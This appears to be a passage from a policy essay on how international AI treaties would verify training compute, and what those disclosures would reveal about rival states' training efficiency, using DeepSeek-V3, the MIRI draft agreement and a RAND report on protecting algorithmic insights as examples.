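Verified telemetry from the V3 cluster would have confirmed or refuted the reported figure of 2.788 million chip-hours within weeks. Combined with the published weights, it would also have let outsiders check the token count, which they had to take on trust. A measurement accurate to 20 percent would have put a true count of 14.8 trillion tokens between about 12 and 18 trillion, which is precise enough to rule out a twofold understatement.

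That conclusion would hold only for the site with the sensors. The monitoring state would have needed to count DeepSeek's other chips, which Patel and colleagues describe as spread over several places, to rule out a second run elsewhere. A full inventory would also have settled whether the company had 50,000 Hopper chips or a third of that computing power, and whether any of its chips were H100s, but it would not have shown how any banned chips reached China.

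Measuring chip-hours across all of DeepSeek's sites would have narrowed the dispute over its spending without settling it. The total would have shown how much computation went into experiments, but a state would have needed DeepSeek's records to decide which experiments belonged to V3, and it couldn't have learned salaries or purchase prices from power use.

Telemetry would have provided very little evidence about distillation, because training on a trillion tokens of ChatGPT's answers takes the same number of operations as training on a trillion tokens of ordinary web pages. OpenAI's logs of who used its models, and how heavily, would be better evidence. R1-Lite is a partial exception, because DeepSeek made it in-house and sensors could have recorded the work.

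Sensors in China also could not have settled whether V3 was a breakthrough. Analysts who accepted DeepSeek's figure still disagreed, because they compared it with different American models and assumed different rates of progress. They most needed to know Anthropic's training compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei declined to publish it, but the American government could have requested it without a treaty.

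## What treaty proposals would disclose, and what the estimate is worth

The main treaty proposals are designed to check compliance with AI rules. Some would also give a rival the compute figure needed to estimate training efficiency, while others would keep it hidden.

### Who would see the compute figures

Limits on training compute have appeared in draft treaties since at least 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets a "Moratorium Threshold" of computing power above which states would agree not to develop AI systems. Later proposals go into more detail about verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for states to check each other's data centers, as do Baker and colleagues and *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager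 and colleagues.

MIRI has drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement, and the drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist.

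| Proposal | Who would see the compute figures | Totals or compliance only | Main protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | An international technical body, the United States and China | An estimated total for each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Supervised, logged access |
| Baker and colleagues | Devices that both states have vetted | Compliance could be enough | Confidential analysis of the data |
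| Scher and Thiergart | The other state or trusted hardware, depending on the method | Evidence that too few chip-hours remain for a banned run | A data center that both sides trust |
| Harack and colleagues | A data center that both states have checked | Compliance could be enough | Privacy-preserving computation |

The MIRI draft would require the most disclosure. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the host state would have to give the technical body access to the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished one, and would have to pass all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to both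 governments.

Each government would therefore know the other's planned compute for every run of this size. Its inspectors would also check the other's code against a list of permitted techniques. They could read many of the methods directly, so they would have little need to infer them from an efficiency ratio.

It is less clear whether the governments would see test scores. Under one article, the technical body can test the models and "may provide a summary" of the results. Another requires it to hand over whatever it generates that bears on compliance. The draft doesn't make clear which article applies to scores. It also doesn't discuss whether either government might use the compute reports to estimate the other's efficiency.

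Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI. Their safeguards include a log of who looked at what and a rule against inspectors removing data or storage devices. These safeguards make copying harder, but an inspector who understood a new technique could still remember it.

Their appendix sketches a milder stage that could come years before the full treaty. The United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on the purpose and abilities of their most important systems and the location and capacity of their data centers. They would also announce major training runs in advance. The reports would leave out model weights and algorithms, but a state that knew how capable a model was, and the most computing its developer could have used, could put a lower bound on the developer's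 efficiency.

Baker and colleagues want verification to reveal much less. They define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access. Vetted devices would analyse the sensor readings confidentially, so a rival might learn only that a model took "fewer than X operations" to train. The summary of their report does not mention efficiency estimates. Their examples of what needs protecting do not include compute totals, so a scheme could meet their definition and still disclose the total.

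The approach Scher and Thiergart describe could reveal a great deal or very little. A data center would keep a register of its chips' work and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a prohibited run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. With the chips at half their peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 560,000 chip-hours, or 2.6 percent of the total, so the host would have to account for more than 97 percent to rule one out.

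A monitoring state that saw such a register would have an almost complete record of the host's training runs and experiments. Trusted hardware could instead check the register and release only the result. Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the links between groups of chips so that the chips could answer users but not train a large model together. This would need no access to code. In their executive summary, they propose model tests to check that a rival's AI is progressing slowly, but do not discuss combining the scores with compute figures to estimate efficiency.

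Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. They propose a data center, checked by both states, that would run the verification without exposing the underlying data. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They design their schemes to work even if algorithmic progress is rapid.

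### Why a compute limit needs the estimate

A fixed FLOP limit allows stronger models every year as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use the 2024 language-model study's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the efficiency formula implies that models trained at the limit would gain about 0.18 points of capability a year. Over five years they would gain 0.92 points, which is most of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

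To keep the permitted ability constant, the limit would have to fall as fast as efficiency rose. The draft treaty also leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and that allowance would have to shrink at the same rate. The table shows how soon the two limits would become hard to enforce.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to 10²² FLOP | Years until the 16-chip allowance would have to fall to one chip |
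|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20-fold | 1.5 | 0.9 |

A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the original rule would affect few hobbyists. Once a single chip was enough to matter, inspectors would have to look for machines in offices and homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

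A treaty could fail if it relied on the wrong rate of efficiency growth. If the technical body lowered the limit threefold a year while efficiency grew sixfold, the effective compute of permitted models would double every year. Lowering the limit too fast would ban harmless models and give states a reason to leave. The draft's threefold figure is a weak basis for deciding how fast to lower the limit, and Scher himself has guessed 20-fold for catch-up progress.

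The draft's main answer is to prohibit research that would make training general-purpose AI much more efficient, because AI could still become more capable through better algorithms if only compute were limited. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also expect some progress to continue despite the ban, so the technical body would test models trained with known amounts of compute and use the results to revise the limits. This would in effect be an estimate of the whole field's training efficiency.

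The same tests could help enforce the research ban. If a host's efficiency kept rising, it might be using forbidden methods or hiding part of its compute. A monitoring state normally has to find out which, but either would violate this treaty. The monitoring state would still have to allow for errors in the scores, which could make a host seem to improve when its methods had not changed.

Politics could also block an adjustment. The head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. A host with unusually efficient methods would gain most from a generous limit, so it would have a reason to oppose lowering it, or to make its models look weak when the technical body tested them. Neither government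 would likely accept a lower limit based on an estimate it could not check.

### What three reporting rules would reveal

An agreement could require the host to report its exact training compute, a range, or only whether it stayed under a limit. The table uses the worked example from the formula to show how much each rule would reveal. In that example, the host used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the reference developer would need 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the host's model, so the efficiency ratio R is 11. The table assumes that the state can test the model and that its scores are exact.

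| Rule | What the state learns about the host's compute | What it can infer about R |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 |
| Narrow range | 3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.5 to 18 |
| Wide range | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.5 to 55 |
| Yes or no, limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | Under the limit | At least 5.5 |
| Yes or no, limit of 10²⁶ FLOP | Under the limit | At least 0.55 |

An exact compute total would give the state its best possible estimate, but the uncertainty in the benchmark scores would remain. The total must also count the right work. The MIRI draft calls for an estimate before the run starts, which would miss later restarts and changes of plan. Its definition of a training run also includes large searches for good training settings, which would inflate the total.

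Reporting a range instead of an exact total only partly conceals a host's efficiency. With an exact total, R is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. The narrow range in the table raises that to about 1.7, and the wide range raises it to 2.2. To keep its efficiency secret, a host would need a much wider range, such as the hundredfold gap between the MIRI draft's two thresholds, which would leave R uncertain by a factor of four.

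A yes-or-no answer gives only a minimum for R, and a lower compute limit gives a higher minimum. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the state learns only that the host is at least about half as efficient as the reference developer. If a host produced a model this good under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to be at least 55 times as efficient as the reference developer.

A strict limit would also lead developers to train close to it, since using less compute would make their models less capable. If the monitoring state could assume that the host had used between half the limit and all of it, it would know the compute to within a factor of two and could estimate the host's rate of improvement from benchmark scores alone. A rule meant to reveal only compliance would therefore reveal almost as much as a reported compute total when the limit is strict, which is when the treaty would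 have the greatest effect.

Repeated questions would have a similar effect. Three more yes-or-no answers, each halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, would narrow a tenfold range to a factor of 1.3. An agreement that let a state choose which limits to ask about would therefore nearly disclose the total. Setting the limits in advance would prevent this.

An international body could keep the totals to itself and tell each state only whether its rival had complied. It could adjust the limits without revealing any one host's efficiency, although each adjustment would show how fast the field was improving. If it cut a limit fivefold, every government could infer that the best methods the body had tested were about five times as efficient as before. The MIRI draft rules this arrangement out because the United States and China might not trust a body that knew more than they did.

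Missile treaties have required states to share data that also described their weapons. Scher and colleagues recount that under START I, signed in 1991, Washington and Moscow shared almost all the telemetry that missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the playback equipment and formatting information needed to read it. The data served to check limits on missile performance, but the other side's engineers could also use it to see how the missile flew. New START, signed in 2010, covered far less, with exchanges on no more than five launches a year. An AI agreement could similarly require exact figures for only a few training runs. If the host could choose the runs, though, it might pick those that used its most ordinary methods.

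### What a state could do with the estimate

The most direct use of the estimate is to judge which state is ahead. Chip counts alone can mislead, because a host with a quarter of a rival's chips and an efficiency ratio of 4 can train an equally good model in the same time. A state that knew both the chip counts and the efficiency ratio could better judge whether export controls were working. It could also better judge whether it would gain or lose from a treaty that held both sides to the same FLOP limit, since the more efficient side would have the better models.

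The estimate would also help the state work out how long it would have to respond if the host broke the agreement. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with the reference developer's methods. A host with 10,000 H100s running at half speed would need about 230 days to train it if its R was 1, but 58 days if its R was 4. The MIRI draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before it withdraws, but a state that cheated would not give any.

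The estimate can also show a state that its own training could be more efficient. If a rival matched an American model with a tenth of the compute, American engineers would know that large savings were possible and could justify an expensive search for them. The United States would first have to rule out distillation and hidden compute, because otherwise its developers could spend months looking for an algorithm the rival never had. A state that was already more efficient than its rival would learn much less.

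An efficiency estimate could also help an intelligence agency choose its targets. A sudden rise in one developer's ratio would suggest that it had found a way to train more efficiently between two models, and roughly when. Choosing well matters because even the most capable agencies can run only a few operations at full strength. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes such an operation as taking about 1,000 experts several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. A more ordinary state operation takes about 100 people and $10 million over a year, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 of those annually.

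### How valuable the methods are

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study how developers could protect algorithmic insights, defined as techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They drew on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts judged how feasible various attacks would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states, and whether five levels of security would stop those attacks. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. They also held follow-up interviews and searched the literature.

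A study lists 44 ways to steal an insight. Six are not in RAND's earlier study of model weights, including shoulder surfing, drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, and recruiting or exploiting former staff. The experts considered some attacks feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, because they rely on mistakes such as exposed passwords. They ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious threat. Weights are large files that a company can secure, whereas an insight may exist in code, documents and researchers' memories, and some of the most important insights are short enough to pass on in a phone call.

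According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a stolen training method can be worth more than a stolen model, because a thief can use the model's weights at once but can apply the method to every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have improved each new generation of its models.

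A stolen training recipe is of little direct use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief might sell it. Some insights give a lead of only weeks before someone else discovers them or something better comes along, while others may stay valuable for years.

The report gives better evidence of how insights leak than of how valuable they are. The experts rated attacks and defences, and the researchers state that they did not try to quantify the damage from any theft. They base their case for the value of insights partly on the same threefold yearly gain that the MIRI draft uses. They combine this gain with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so that effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year. They also cite DeepSeek as a developer that competed with leading American models on a tenth of the compute, but the gap is that large only in the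 comparison with Meta.

### How much a rival already knows

Sceptics can fairly object that an efficiency ratio does not reveal the method behind it, since quite different sets of techniques can produce the same ratio. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that outsiders can notice some insights, such as the idea of a model that reasons before it answers, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. A state that learned only that its rival was three times as efficient would still have to find the cause by experiment or espionage. The estimate is at best a reason to look for the method, which holds most of the value.

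Public information also reduces what telemetry could add. Analysts calculated DeepSeek-V3's compute without a treaty. If public sources put a model's compute within a factor of two, exact telemetry would seldom change a state's view of that model, though it would help a state that was following one developer over several years.

The objection is much weaker for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose developers published neither weights nor compute. But the leading Chinese developers have often published enough for outsiders to estimate the compute. If an agreement required exact totals from both sides, China would therefore learn more about American developers than the United States would learn about Chinese ones. The United States would mainly confirm figures that Chinese companies had already published, so American negotiators would have good reason to resist such a rule.
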